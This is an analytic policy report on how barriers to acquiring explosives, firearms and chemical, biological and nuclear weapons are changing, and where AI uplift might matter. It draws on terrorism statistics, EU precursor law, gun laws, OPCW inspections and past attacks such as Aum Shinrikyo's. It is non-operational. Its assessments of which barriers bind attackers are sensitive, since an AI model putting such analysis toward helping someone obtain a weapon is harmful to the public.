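# How barriers to chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional weapons are changing, and where AI help would matter first

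## What stands between an actor and a weapon?

Conventional weapons are firearms and explosives. Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic chemicals, biological weapons with disease-causing organisms or toxins from living things, and nuclear weapons with energy from splitting or fusing atoms. To use any of these, an actor has to obtain material and equipment, know how to work with them, and deliver the weapon to a target. Each step presents barriers, and much of the law on weapons exists to keep those barriers high.

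Barriers to weapons fall as prices drop and machines get simpler, and rise as governments tighten licensing or secure materials. General-purpose AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, are a newer influence because they can explain scientific procedures and help users find out what went wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by independent experts from many countries, several developers released models in 2025 with added protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. How much such help matters depends on the other barriers a novice faces, and it differs between the four kinds of weapon, called routes here.

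### Four barriers and five stages

Every route to a weapon involves barriers of material, equipment, skill and delivery, but how hard each is to overcome varies greatly between routes. Material is the substance of the weapon or the ingredients for it, and it is harder to get when shops must see a licence before selling a controlled product. Equipment covers machines, tools and premises, and it is harder to get when manufacturers must check foreign buyers before shipping specialised machines. Skill is the ability to make material and equipment do what the actor wants. Good instructions don't guarantee it, just as a person can follow a good bread recipe and still bake a hard, dense loaf. Delivery covers everything between a finished weapon and its target, including security measures such as bag searches at a stadium gate.

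Analysts of weapons programmes more often divide the work into successive stages. *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, uses five and builds its expert survey around them. The stages correspond to the barriers roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the actor does | Barriers that weigh most |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Works out what to make and how | Skill |
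| Acquisition | Obtains source materials, machines and premises | Material, equipment |
| Production | Moves from a small trial to the amount wanted | Skill, equipment |
| Weaponisation | Turns the product into a usable weapon | Skill, equipment |
| Delivery | Gets the weapon to its target | Delivery |

The right-hand column is a simplification. Every row requires skill, but the skill differs from row to row, and a person who can design something in a laboratory may not know how to produce it in quantity. Bajema and Zarka stress that an actor has to master every stage, so help with research alone is not enough to get anyone to delivery. An actor who buys or steals a finished weapon skips most of these stages, which is far more realistic for firearms than for the other weapons compared here.

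Police, customs officers and inspectors have no row of their own because they act on all five. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from developing, acquiring, manufacturing, possessing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The ban also covers attempting, assisting or financing these activities, so a person can commit an offence long before a weapon exists. States must also account for sensitive materials, protect them physically and control their export. The resolution does not cover firearms and ordinary explosives, which national law regulates instead.

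The risk of detection makes weapons work harder, as well as exposing people to prison. Actors who have to hide cannot advertise for staff or ask a colleague why something failed, and they may have to settle for whatever supplier will deal with them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how export controls push covert programmes towards equipment from scattered sources that does not fit together. The programme then needs more experiments, which expose gaps in what its people know, so controls on equipment also raise the level of skill required.

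### What instructions leave out

Written instructions carry only some of what a skilled person knows. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, finds it in individuals, in teams and in an organisation's working habits. Individuals sometimes don't notice that they are doing anything special. Teams have knowledge that no single member has, and it tends to be lost when the team breaks up. She argues that even an accurate protocol needs adapting to the local equipment, supplies and conditions, and that a beginner cannot tell which parts to adapt.

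Some doubt that tacit knowledge is a dependable barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create "a false sense of security". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a middle position, saying that AI systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, for instance by troubleshooting a laboratory procedure.

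Part of this disagreement is about what the term covers. Once somebody writes down an experienced technician's tip, a language model can pass it on, but manual dexterity and a team's habit of working together can't be transferred that way. It is therefore useful to ask, for each task, how much of the missing skill someone could put into words. The answer may differ between a chemical process and a living organism.

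### Height, rate and the constraint that binds

A barrier's height is the money, time and people an actor now needs to get past it, and the risk of detection in trying. Its rate of change is how quickly that height is rising or falling. Erosion is a fall in height over time, and hardening is a rise, usually through law, inspection, physical security or the removal of material.

How hard a barrier is to overcome is easy to confuse with how fast it is weakening, because news about technology is mostly about change. A barrier to a nuclear or biological weapon can weaken quickly and still remain, for a long time, much harder to overcome than an unchanged barrier to a conventional weapon. The rate of change helps predict who might overcome a barrier later, if the trend continues.

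A single barrier can also weaken in one way while strengthening in another. If a product becomes cheaper and its sellers start recording who buys it, buyers need less money but are more likely to be detected. Which change matters more depends on whether the buyer is short of money or afraid of detection.

Even a large reduction in some barriers may not help a particular actor if a different barrier, the binding constraint, is what currently stops them. For example, someone with a licence and a car but no fuel gains nothing from another driving lesson, and any other improvement is little use until they get fuel. Once they have it, something else becomes the binding constraint, perhaps the lack of a map.

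In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that policy experts misjudge biological weapons because they use a framework borrowed from nuclear ones. The main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is scarce material, but she argues that for a biological weapon it is knowledge. Brent and McKelvey's doubts about tacit knowledge apply here too, so her claim about biological weapons is more open to dispute than the claim about nuclear ones.

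Treating one barrier as the binding constraint is an approximation, because barriers trade off against each other to some extent. An actor with money can hire skilled people, and skilled people can sometimes make do with poorer equipment. A numerical model can represent how partial gains combine. But the approximation helps prevent the common mistake of concluding that a weapon has become easier to obtain because one step has become easier.

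### Who is trying

The same barrier can stop one actor and barely delay another. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes actors by six attributes: skill in using AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, existing infrastructure, money and time. For prior knowledge, Zhang draws on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's distinction between novices, who have a general education but no specific expertise; sub-experts, who know a discipline's theory but have no practical experience of weapons development; and experts, who have both the theory and the experience. Four broader classes of actor are enough to compare routes to a weapon.

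A lone novice faces every barrier, and lack of skill is the largest when the weapon has to be made. Novices also have trouble recognising bad advice, whether it comes from a website or an AI system. A trained individual already has some of the skill and may have a job that gives lawful access to a laboratory or regulated materials. However, the employer controls that access and can withdraw it after noticing misuse, and one person seldom has the skills for every stage.

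An organised group can divide the labour and carry on after a failure, but every extra member is another person who may talk. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge inside a programme, so members cannot freely teach each other. A state can pay for facilities and staff over many years and has little to fear from its own police. Its obstacles are more likely to be foreign export controls, inspectors and the reaction of other governments. Bajema and Zarka add bureaucratic inertia and poor coordination between specialists.

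Real actors do not fit neatly into these classes. Zhang gives the example of a small extremist cell that has little money or infrastructure but considerable knowledge and plenty of time. Calling such a cell "low-resource" would be accurate but would leave out the knowledge and time that make it dangerous.

The comparison of routes here covers capability (what an actor could do), not intent (what an actor chooses to do). Bajema and Zarka criticise writing on AI and biological weapons for confusing the two. The experts they interviewed thought that risk analysts overestimate attackers' interest in novel methods, when most non-state actors keep to methods they already know. Conventional weapons are also usually easier to acquire and control, which makes the alternatives less appealing. Lower barriers therefore mean that more people could obtain a weapon, but we can't tell from this how many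 of them would try. Capability and intent are not fully separate, since an actor choosing between routes will presumably consider how hard each one is.

### What AI help is worth

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with an AI system than without it. A chemist who answers a question correctly while using a chatbot shows no uplift if she would have answered it correctly anyway.

Uplift means giving a novice access to things that others already know how to do, or helping an expert work faster or attempt something new. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for novices and call the expert case "raising the ceiling"; here the term covers both, with the actor named. Help to novices would increase the number of people capable of a known kind of harm, whereas help to experts could make the worst harm now achievable more severe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is still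 debated whether AI systems mainly help novices or experts.

AI developers build the distinction between expert and less skilled actors into their capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add protections. Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), assigns the same "High" level to meaningful uplift for a doctoral-level expert working on a novel threat and for a person of medium skill working on a known one. Zhang's survey of other developers' policies found vaguer, undefined labels such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced", and some policies that describe no actor at all. Two companies can therefore appear to report on the same risk while assessing different kinds of actors.

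Results also depend on the point of comparison. Uplift studies often compare people who have an AI system with people who have only internet access. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* instead used a fixed date, so a model meets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools available in 2021 (reproduced in AI Lab Watch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). That wording may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

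Changes that have nothing to do with AI can also alter the value of AI help, because they can shift the binding constraint. If an actor lacks both a machine and the skill to run it, advice on running it is worth almost nothing. If the machine then becomes cheap and easy to buy, only the skill is missing, and the same advice may now be what the actor needs. Tighter controls can have the opposite effect. If a government secures a material the weapon requires, good advice about later stages loses most of its value to an actor who can no longer reach them.

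A trial that compares an AI system with internet access can show little uplift even when the skill barrier has fallen a long way. The more a novice can learn from ordinary online sources, the less the AI system adds, even though the novice is more capable than before. Revill and Jefferson, in a paper on tacit knowledge and bioterrorism, argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Uplift measured against the tools of 2021 would not shrink in this way, because that baseline stays fixed while the internet improves.

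## Are explosives and firearms getting easier or harder to obtain?

The answer depends on the country and the product. In the European Union and Great Britain, private individuals now find it harder to buy the chemicals used in home-made explosives, while the United States lets shopkeepers decide whether to make most of those sales. Heavy fireworks, which are finished explosives, still reach criminals in Europe in large numbers. Guns are easy to buy legally in much of the United States but hard to buy legally in most of Europe, where officials expect the illegal supply to grow. Even before these changes, the barriers to obtaining explosives and firearms were low, at least compared with those for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

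### How little a conventional attack requires

In June 2016 a man with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, Florida, with guns he had bought legally. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in autumn 2001 killed five people, about a tenth as many, although the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government researcher with access to secure laboratories.

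Two cases cannot establish an average, and these two differ in more than the weapon. In some of the letters, the sender told the reader to take penicillin, so he may not have been trying to kill as many people as he could. We also can't infer from five deaths how many people a biological weapon could kill in the worst case. But the comparison illustrates how little skill it takes to use a gun, because the manufacturer has already done the difficult work.

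Worldwide figures are consistent with this. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counted 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2,944 attacks during 2025. Four insurgent organisations that fight mainly with guns and bombs caused 70 per cent of the deaths: Islamic State, the Sahel group JNIM, the Pakistani Taliban and the Somali group al-Shabaab. In Western countries, terrorists killed 57 people, about half of them in two attacks: a shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia and a truck attack in New Orleans.

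Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) covers 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, including failed attempts and plots that police stopped. Stabbings were the most common (15), followed by bombings (11), arson (7) and shootings (5). Two attacks damaged property, one used a vehicle, and four have no recorded method. None of the listed methods is chemical, biological or nuclear. The count includes only what each member state classes as terrorism, so it leaves out much other violence.

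Attackers completed 22 of the 45, killing six people. Lone actors carried out 12 of the completed attacks, nine with a blade and one each with a gun, a vehicle and an incendiary device. Most adults already own a kitchen knife and many can drive, so controls on explosives and guns cannot raise the barrier to every kind of attack. They can still keep an attacker from getting more lethal weapons.

### How the EU controls explosive precursors

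Explosive precursors are chemicals that have lawful uses but can also be used to make explosives. Many are ordinary products for cleaning, gardening or industry, so a government cannot simply ban them. The European Union has tried to distinguish buyers who need them from those who do not, and this is the clearest case of conventional weapons becoming harder to obtain.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since 1 February 2021, divides the chemicals it covers into two groups. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use "restricted" precursors above a set strength, but a member state may license private buyers for some of them, up to a higher limit. The state must first carry out a security screening of the applicant, including a criminal background check, as EUbusiness reported when the rules took effect. "Reportable" precursors stay on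 open sale, but sellers have to watch for suspicious purchases.

Businesses can still buy restricted precursors for their work. The seller must verify the customer's identity and trade, and check that the intended use fits that trade. Sellers must report suspicious transactions involving either group of chemicals to a national contact point within 24 hours. This includes attempted purchases, so the police may still learn of a customer the shop turns away. Businesses must also report significant thefts and losses.

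Online marketplaces must also make sure that traders on their sites know the rules, and must detect and report suspicious transactions. Without these duties, a private buyer whom a local shop had refused could have looked for a less careful seller online.

The 2019 regulation replaced Regulation 98/2013, the EU's first attempt at such controls. The older law let each member state choose between a ban, a licence and a register, in which the buyer showed identification and the seller recorded the sale. As a result, rules differed across the single market. The 2019 regulation abolished the register option, added two chemicals to the restricted list and required security screening for every licence.

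Of the four barriers, the regulation mostly raises the material barrier. A buyer without a licence needs more time and effort to find a restricted chemical, and every attempt carries some risk that a seller will alert the authorities. The regulation does not change the skill barrier, and it does much less about a trained individual whose job gives lawful access, since an order placed through an employer looks like any other.

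The law required the Commission to evaluate the regulation by 2 February 2026. On 26 February, the Commission wrote in its new counter-terrorism agenda, *ProtectEU* (2026), that it "is reviewing" the regulation, but it gave no findings. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that follows the file, dates the Commission's first notice of a revision to July 2024 and its public consultation to the spring of 2025. In that consultation, the European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, officials showed their worry about "alternative" precursors by asking how serious the threat from them is and how to control them. The question points to a weakness of any list-based control. Legislators have to keep adding to the list, and each addition burdens more people who have innocent reasons to buy.

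### Great Britain and the United States

Great Britain runs a similar system under the Poisons Act 1972, which covers dangerous poisons as well as explosive precursors. A private individual needs a Home Office licence to acquire, import, possess or use a regulated substance. Suppliers must report suspicious transactions, thefts and significant losses. The precursor rules were added to the Act while the United Kingdom was an EU member, and the government updated them in 2023, after Brexit, partly to extend the reporting duty to online marketplaces. The British and EU rules are much alike for private buyers, except that EU members may choose not to offer licences at all.

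The United States controls explosives more tightly than the precursor chemicals used to make them. Federal law requires a licence or permit to buy most finished explosives, but it has no general licensing requirement for private buyers of precursors in shops. In 2018 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine compared ways of controlling these retail sales for the Department of Homeland Security. The options ranged from voluntary training for shop staff to licensing, and the committee weighed each against the burden on businesses and lawful users. It recommended more support for voluntary measures and a more rigorous analysis of mandatory ones, but did not endorse a national licence.

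Since then, the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary measures. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the same department, has worked with the FBI to teach shops how to recognize suspicious purchases and whom to call. Congress let the security rules for high-risk chemical sites lapse in 2023.

Even the voluntary programme has had administrative trouble. CISA's Office for Bombing Prevention needs White House approval for the forms it uses to collect information from the public, and the last approval expired in August 2023. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Withdraws OBP ICR Reinstatement Request* (2026), the agency withdrew its request for a new approval in October 2026 and gave no reason. Patrick Coyle, who writes the site, notes that the office cannot legally require anyone to use the forms in the meantime, though it is not a regulator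 and they were presumably voluntary anyway. This is a small matter, but it suggests that the United States is not tightening precursor controls as Europe is.

### Do the controls reduce bombings?

It is hard to tell from attack numbers whether explosives have become easier or harder to obtain in Europe. Terrorist bombings there are rare, and the total number of attacks rises and falls for reasons unrelated to access to chemicals. The Commission's *ProtectEU* agenda counts 57 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2019, 120 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The current rules on explosives precursors have applied since 2021, so they cannot explain either the 2023 peak or the fall that followed. A simple comparison of bombings before and after 2021 would also reflect changes unrelated to the rules.

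In a report on the regulation, the European Commission lists five attacks between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used home-made explosives, in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Lyon and at Parsons Green in London. All five happened after the earlier law, Regulation 98/2013, had begun to apply. The Commission concluded that the earlier law was too loose and tightened it. The attacks could also mean that determined people get hold of the chemicals whatever the law says. The list isn't enough to decide between these explanations, because it includes only attacks that went ahead, not those abandoned for lack of material.

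None of the 12 attacks that lone actors completed in the EU in 2025 involved an explosive, perhaps because the precursor law has made the chemicals too hard or too risky to buy. Europol gives another reason why most attacks are simple: the perpetrators often lack experience and have no network to guide them. If that explains the absence of explosives, these attackers are limited mainly by skill, and the law prevents less than the figure suggests. Europol also reports that people preparing attacks in 2025 still relied on publicly available precursors and online manuals, so the controls clearly leave gaps.

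The bombing figures are also hard to interpret because Europol's 11 bombings include plots that the police stopped. If a shop assistant reports a strange purchase and officers arrest the buyer, the control has worked as intended, but Europol still counts the plot as a bombing.

That matters because early detection may be the more valuable half of the law. A person who has to look for a seller, apply for something or try again after a refusal gives other people more time to notice. Police stop many plots in the West, although inexperienced plotters are much easier to catch. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that between 2022 and 2025 the authorities foiled 97 per cent of plots involving a minor and 68 per cent of those involving only adults. But precursor controls don't account for all of this. Two young men in Belgium who tried to make explosives in September 2025 for an attack on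 a public figure were detected through their internet searches.

Better evidence would be how often a supplier's report started an investigation, and how often suspects in a foiled plot were found to have tried and failed to buy a restricted chemical. The Commission's programme for monitoring the "outputs, results and impact" of the regulation, mentioned by EUbusiness, could provide these figures. Until they are published, the case for the controls rests mainly on the reasonable argument that a bomb-maker needs material. That argument doesn't show how many would-be bombers give up and how many choose another method.

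### What attackers use instead

Criminologists call a change of method in response to a control "displacement". It can cancel the control's benefit, but it doesn't always. If a would-be bomber uses a knife instead, the attack will usually kill fewer people, so the control saves lives even though it doesn't prevent the attack. Six deaths in 22 completed attacks is a low toll for the EU, probably in part because blades were the most common weapon. A vehicle, however, can kill as many people as a bomb. The New Orleans attacker killed 14 people with a truck, and an attacker in Nice in 2016 killed 86, more than most terrorist bombs have.

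Changes in the mix of methods are weak evidence of displacement, however. In 2024 the most common method in the EU was arson, with 22 attacks, followed by bombing (summarised in eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*). In 2025 there were only seven arson attacks, and stabbing was the most common method. The more likely explanation is that different people were attacking, each with their usual methods. Left-wing and anarchist groups, who mostly attack buildings and vehicles, carried out 21 attacks in 2024 and only 12 in 2025, while the number of jihadist attacks stayed at 24.

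The shift towards ready-made explosives is more worrying. Europol lists heavy professional fireworks and military ordnance such as hand grenades among the continuing threats. Attackers who use them avoid the step that takes the most skill in building a home-made device, and precursor laws do not cover ready-made explosives.

Dutch police counted 1,525 attacks with explosives in 2025, and attackers often use heavy fireworks, according to Jacobs in *EU to introduce stricter rules for fireworks after appeal by the Netherlands*. Europol recorded one terrorist attack in the country that year, so nearly all of the 1,525 must have been other crimes. The count is therefore weak evidence of terrorists' intentions, but it is good evidence of their access to explosives, because they could draw on the same supply.

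Dutch law has banned these fireworks for private users since 2020, but the attacks continue. National bans have a limited effect when goods move freely across borders and neighbouring countries apply different rules. The EU's Pyrotechnics Directive sets common standards for fireworks but lets each government restrict sales further, according to a Commission spokesperson in The Brussels Times' *Fireworks in EU*. An evaluation of the directive, published in September 2025, found that high-risk professional fireworks were widely available to unauthorised people. France, Sweden and the Netherlands have asked for stricter rules. According to Jacobs, the Commission has promised a proposal, which may include a Europe-wide permit for professional users and a product-tracing system, but new rules might not apply until 2030.

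The EU has restricted ordinary shops as a source of explosives, but criminal suppliers are still available. An isolated novice who would otherwise have relied on shops probably finds explosives harder to get than in 2019, while someone with criminal contacts may not.

### Guns: legal owners, traffickers and home workshops

Legal access to firearms differs more between countries than it has changed within most of them. In the United States, the Constitution protects a right to own guns. Federal law requires licensed dealers to run background checks on buyers, and states add their own rules, which vary widely in strictness. EU members require authorisation and a good reason for owning a gun. Great Britain banned almost all private handguns in 1997, after a school shooting at Dunblane. These differences very likely help to explain why so few lone attackers in Europe use guns. The main obstacle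 for a novice in Europe is getting a weapon, which is hardly an obstacle for many Americans.

Licensing does not keep guns from every attacker. Australia tightened its gun laws after a massacre in 1996 and went almost thirty years without a mass shooting as deadly as the one at Bondi Beach in December 2025, when two attackers killed 15 people. Police said one of them held a firearms licence. Background checks cover what a person has already done, so they do little about an owner with a clean record who becomes dangerous later.

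Illegal supply matters more where weapons are hard to get legally. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), prepared for a new law on gun crime, says illicit firearms are widely available in the EU and forecasts that availability will rise once the war in Ukraine ends or settles down. Wars leave behind large stocks of weapons and many people with a reason to sell them, as the conflicts in the former Yugoslavia did in the 1990s. Weapons also move between wars. The Institute for Economics & Peace attributes part of al-Shabaab's advance in Somalia in 2025 to arms from the Houthis in Yemen.

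Nobody can say with confidence how fast the illegal supply of guns in Europe is growing. The Commission admits that it cannot estimate the number of illicit guns because member states do not collect comparable data. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's work, noticed the same weakness. In its second opinion on the proposal, *Impact assessment / Firearms trafficking Directive* (2026), the Board acknowledged that the Commission had become more open about the limits of its data, but still approved the work only "with reservations". The prediction about Ukraine is plausible, but much will depend on how well Ukraine and its neighbours guard their stocks and borders.

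The proposed directive would make gun crimes and their penalties more alike across the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU targets firearms trafficking with tough penalties, rules on 3D printing* reports that every member state would have to set a maximum sentence of at least eight years for trafficking or illegally manufacturing firearms, at least five for illegal possession, and at least four for tampering with the markings that let police trace a gun. Each country would also set up a national office to help trace weapons across borders and would record a minimum set of facts about every gun its police seize.

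Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so none of this is law yet. Longer prison sentences are unlikely to deter an attacker who expects to die, but they could deter the people who sell to him, who usually do it for money and want to avoid prison. The plan for shared records may be more useful, because officials now know little about where the guns come from.

American law on untraceable guns has also tightened, though less. A "ghost gun" is a firearm without a serial number, often assembled at home by its owner. Federal law generally allows people to make guns for their own use, but in 2022 the federal firearms bureau ruled that some parts kits count as firearms, so sellers must put serial numbers on them and run background checks on buyers. In March 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the rule as a whole. Several states ban ghost guns outright.

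3D printing draws the most attention, and the Commission expects it to make home-made guns more available. Under the proposed directive, illegally creating, acquiring, possessing or sharing a printing blueprint would carry a maximum sentence of at least two years. Printing makes guns easier to obtain mainly in countries where they are hard to buy. Making a reliable gun also still takes skill. In 2019, a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with guns he had made himself. He killed two people, but his weapons jammed repeatedly.

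## Are the barriers to chemical weapons falling?

Some barriers to chemical weapons are falling, but mostly not the ones that limited past attackers. Poisonous industrial chemicals have been easy to find for decades, and the United States no longer requires the sites that hold the most dangerous ones to guard them against terrorists. But governments have destroyed the chemical weapons they declared, and they inspect and license the ingredients of the classic warfare agents. The groups that tried hardest to use chemical weapons could usually get the material but had trouble making a good-quality agent and spreading it. The record of attacks does not suggest that either task has become much easier.

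### What well-resourced groups achieved

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs, had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited talented young scientists. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on crowded trains in the Tokyo subway. The attack injured thousands and killed 14 people, including one who died of her injuries in 2020. The death toll was about a quarter of that from a lone gunman's attack in Orlando, though purer sarin could have killed many more.

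Aum lacked skill and a good means of delivery, not money, material or equipment. It built its own chemical plant, and Japan had no specific law against making sarin until the month after the attack. But the cult's chemists never reliably produced large amounts of good-quality sarin, and its members had only a crude way of releasing what they had. The risk of detection had been low for years, but by the time of the attack the leaders expected a police raid, and the hurry made both problems worse.

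From late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to a series of bombs. It did not have to make the chlorine, which is widely available in the region for treating water. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network, said that the blasts killed people but the chlorine did not. His role may have biased him, and the gas did make many people ill, but his account suggests that delivery was the barrier that limited the group. Getting chlorine became an obstacle only when American forces began securing supplies and hunting the bomb-makers.

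The Islamic State had far more resources than either group. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters, taxed a population larger than New York City's and held territory where no police force could raid its workshops. It used chlorine dozens of times. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made sulfur mustard, a blistering agent, but at lower concentrations than armies had used in the First World War. Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the chapter on chemical weapons in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), says the group failed to turn the agent into a proper weapon and had no adequate doctrine for using it. A lack of skill therefore limited the Islamic State in both production and weaponisation, which led to poor delivery.

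Governments have done much worse harm with chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and more than 1,400 by the American government's estimate. UN inspectors confirmed the sarin, and Western governments blamed the Syrian army. An army can train specialists for years and test its weapons, which a group in hiding can hardly do. The failures of Aum and the Islamic State therefore reflect the limits of those organisations more than any inherent limit on chemical weapons.

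### The treaty and its inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Any chemical intended as a weapon counts as one, whether or not the treaty lists it (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025, a guide for model UN students). Chlorine, for example, is unlisted because industry and waterworks need it, but a government that fills a bomb with it still breaks the treaty.

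The lists are mainly meant to show inspectors where to look. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the treaty there, describes three schedules of chemicals and a fourth category for plants. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and close precursors with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes those in Schedule 3 in bulk. The fourth category covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals but have similar technology.

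Governments must declare the relevant chemicals and facilities every year, according to the treaty text quoted in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW then sends inspectors to compare the declarations with what they find and to check that plants are not secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors have to give only 24 hours' notice before visiting a declared Schedule 1 facility, according to India's National Authority.

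The pandemic interrupted the OPCW's industry inspections, and they have not fully recovered. The OPCW used to carry out 241 a year but planned 210 for 2026, with a return to 241 in 2027. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation urged the OPCW to return to 241 as promised. The shortfall weakens oversight only slightly, because several thousand plants are open to inspection and most go years without a visit at either rate.

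Inspections are better at catching governments than small groups. Blum points out that a weapons programme becomes harder to hide as it grows, because an army also needs munitions, stores and trained troops. The few grams or kilograms needed for an assassination leave much less to find. Inspectors visit declared factories and would not come across a secret workshop, so finding one is a job for the police.

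Even so, the OPCW (2026) describes full implementation of the treaty as "in itself a contribution" to fighting terrorism. Members have to make chemical weapons a crime in their own law, and the OPCW monitors trade in scheduled chemicals for signs of diversion. These measures would make Aum's purchases riskier today, but they would do much less against a group that uses chlorine.

### Destroyed stockpiles, and what nobody declared

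On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared chemical stockpile. No other OPCW member had any declared weapons left. The OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes. Governments have also destroyed 74 former production plants and converted 23 to peaceful use.

The destruction of chemical weapons stocks and plants is probably the clearest example of a barrier to chemical weapons rising. A group that cannot make a good weapon now has far fewer finished ones to steal. It is also harder for a government to return to large-scale chemical warfare, since it would have to rebuild both the plants and the stocks.

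The achievement covers only the weapons that governments declared. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the treaty when the destruction ended, and old or abandoned munitions still turn up in many countries. Declarations can also be misleading. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 after the Ghouta attack, and its declared stocks were gone by early 2016, but its forces used sarin again in 2017.

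Inspectors are still working out what Syria kept. In August 2025, experts from the fallen Assad government told the OPCW about a location with undeclared items. Poor security delayed a visit until 2026, and the OPCW (2026) advised the new authorities to guard the items where they were, because some could count as chemical weapons. In March 2026, a UN briefer told the Security Council that at least two other sites might need declaring, but that conflict in the region had put further visits on hold (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). Until inspectors finish, someone else could reach leftover material first.

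### Export controls in a larger industry

National governments control most trade in chemicals and chemical equipment through licensing. The Australia Group, an informal body of more than 40 governments, tries to make these licences consistent. It first met in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Members agree on common lists of chemical ingredients and of manufacturing equipment that has both civilian and weapons uses. They also tell each other about sales they have refused, so that a buyer turned away in one country cannot simply order from another.

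The group has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. Its influence also depends on how much of the world's industry its members control, and that share has fallen. China, now by far the largest chemical producer, is not a member, although it has its own export controls. More countries can now supply both the chemicals and the machines, so more officials have to recognise suspicious orders.

Blum also expects suspicious purchases to become harder to recognise. He warns that a government could set up a shell company that claims to develop drugs, and that each of its purchases might look completely innocent. A small group could in principle do the same, but would have less money to keep up the pretence. When the last declared stockpile was destroyed, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, named more sophisticated equipment and production methods among the pressures on the treaty.

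Recent controls on drug precursors, the chemicals from which illegal drugs are made, show how quickly a government can tighten trade in chemicals. On 22 September 2026, China raised the number of chemicals that need a permit for export to the United States, Mexico and Canada from 16 to 18, effective the same day (Xinhua, *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada*, 2026). Exporters also need permits to send 41 listed chemicals to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, but they don't need permits to send the listed chemicals elsewhere. The European Union is revising its own drug precursor rules, partly because traffickers keep switching to unlisted substitutes.

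These controls are meant to limit the supply of illegal drugs, so they do not show that chemical weapons have become harder to make. They resemble weapons controls in method, combining a list of chemicals with permits and checks on the destination. Like the lists of explosive precursors, these lists lag behind the substitutes. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem by banning chemicals according to purpose, but its inspectors still rely on schedules, which change slowly. After the attempted murder of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in March 2018, members took until June 2020 to add that agent's chemical family to Schedule 1.

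American officials have called fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, a weapon of mass destruction. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) argues that this label confuses the discussion and serves to justify military operations. Blum does list fentanyl-like compounds among the drugs that a state might develop as weapons to incapacitate people, but a trafficker who sells fentanyl to users has not overcome the barriers to a chemical attack.

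### American sites without binding rules

The clearest recent weakening of these barriers is in the United States. From 2007, a federal programme called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards set security rules for sites whose chemicals terrorists might steal or release. Sites had to report certain chemicals if they held more than a set amount. If CISA, which ran the programme, judged a site high-risk, its owner had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, including those for fences, access and staff checks. Inspectors came about every two years.

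The programme needed Congress to renew it, and the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but the Senate never took up the bill. Senator Rand Paul objected that the programme burdened businesses and duplicated other federal rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). There was some evidence of duplication. In 2021 federal auditors had found some overlap between the standards and six of the eight other chemical security programmes they examined, but they had also found gaps, because the law exempted certain sites.

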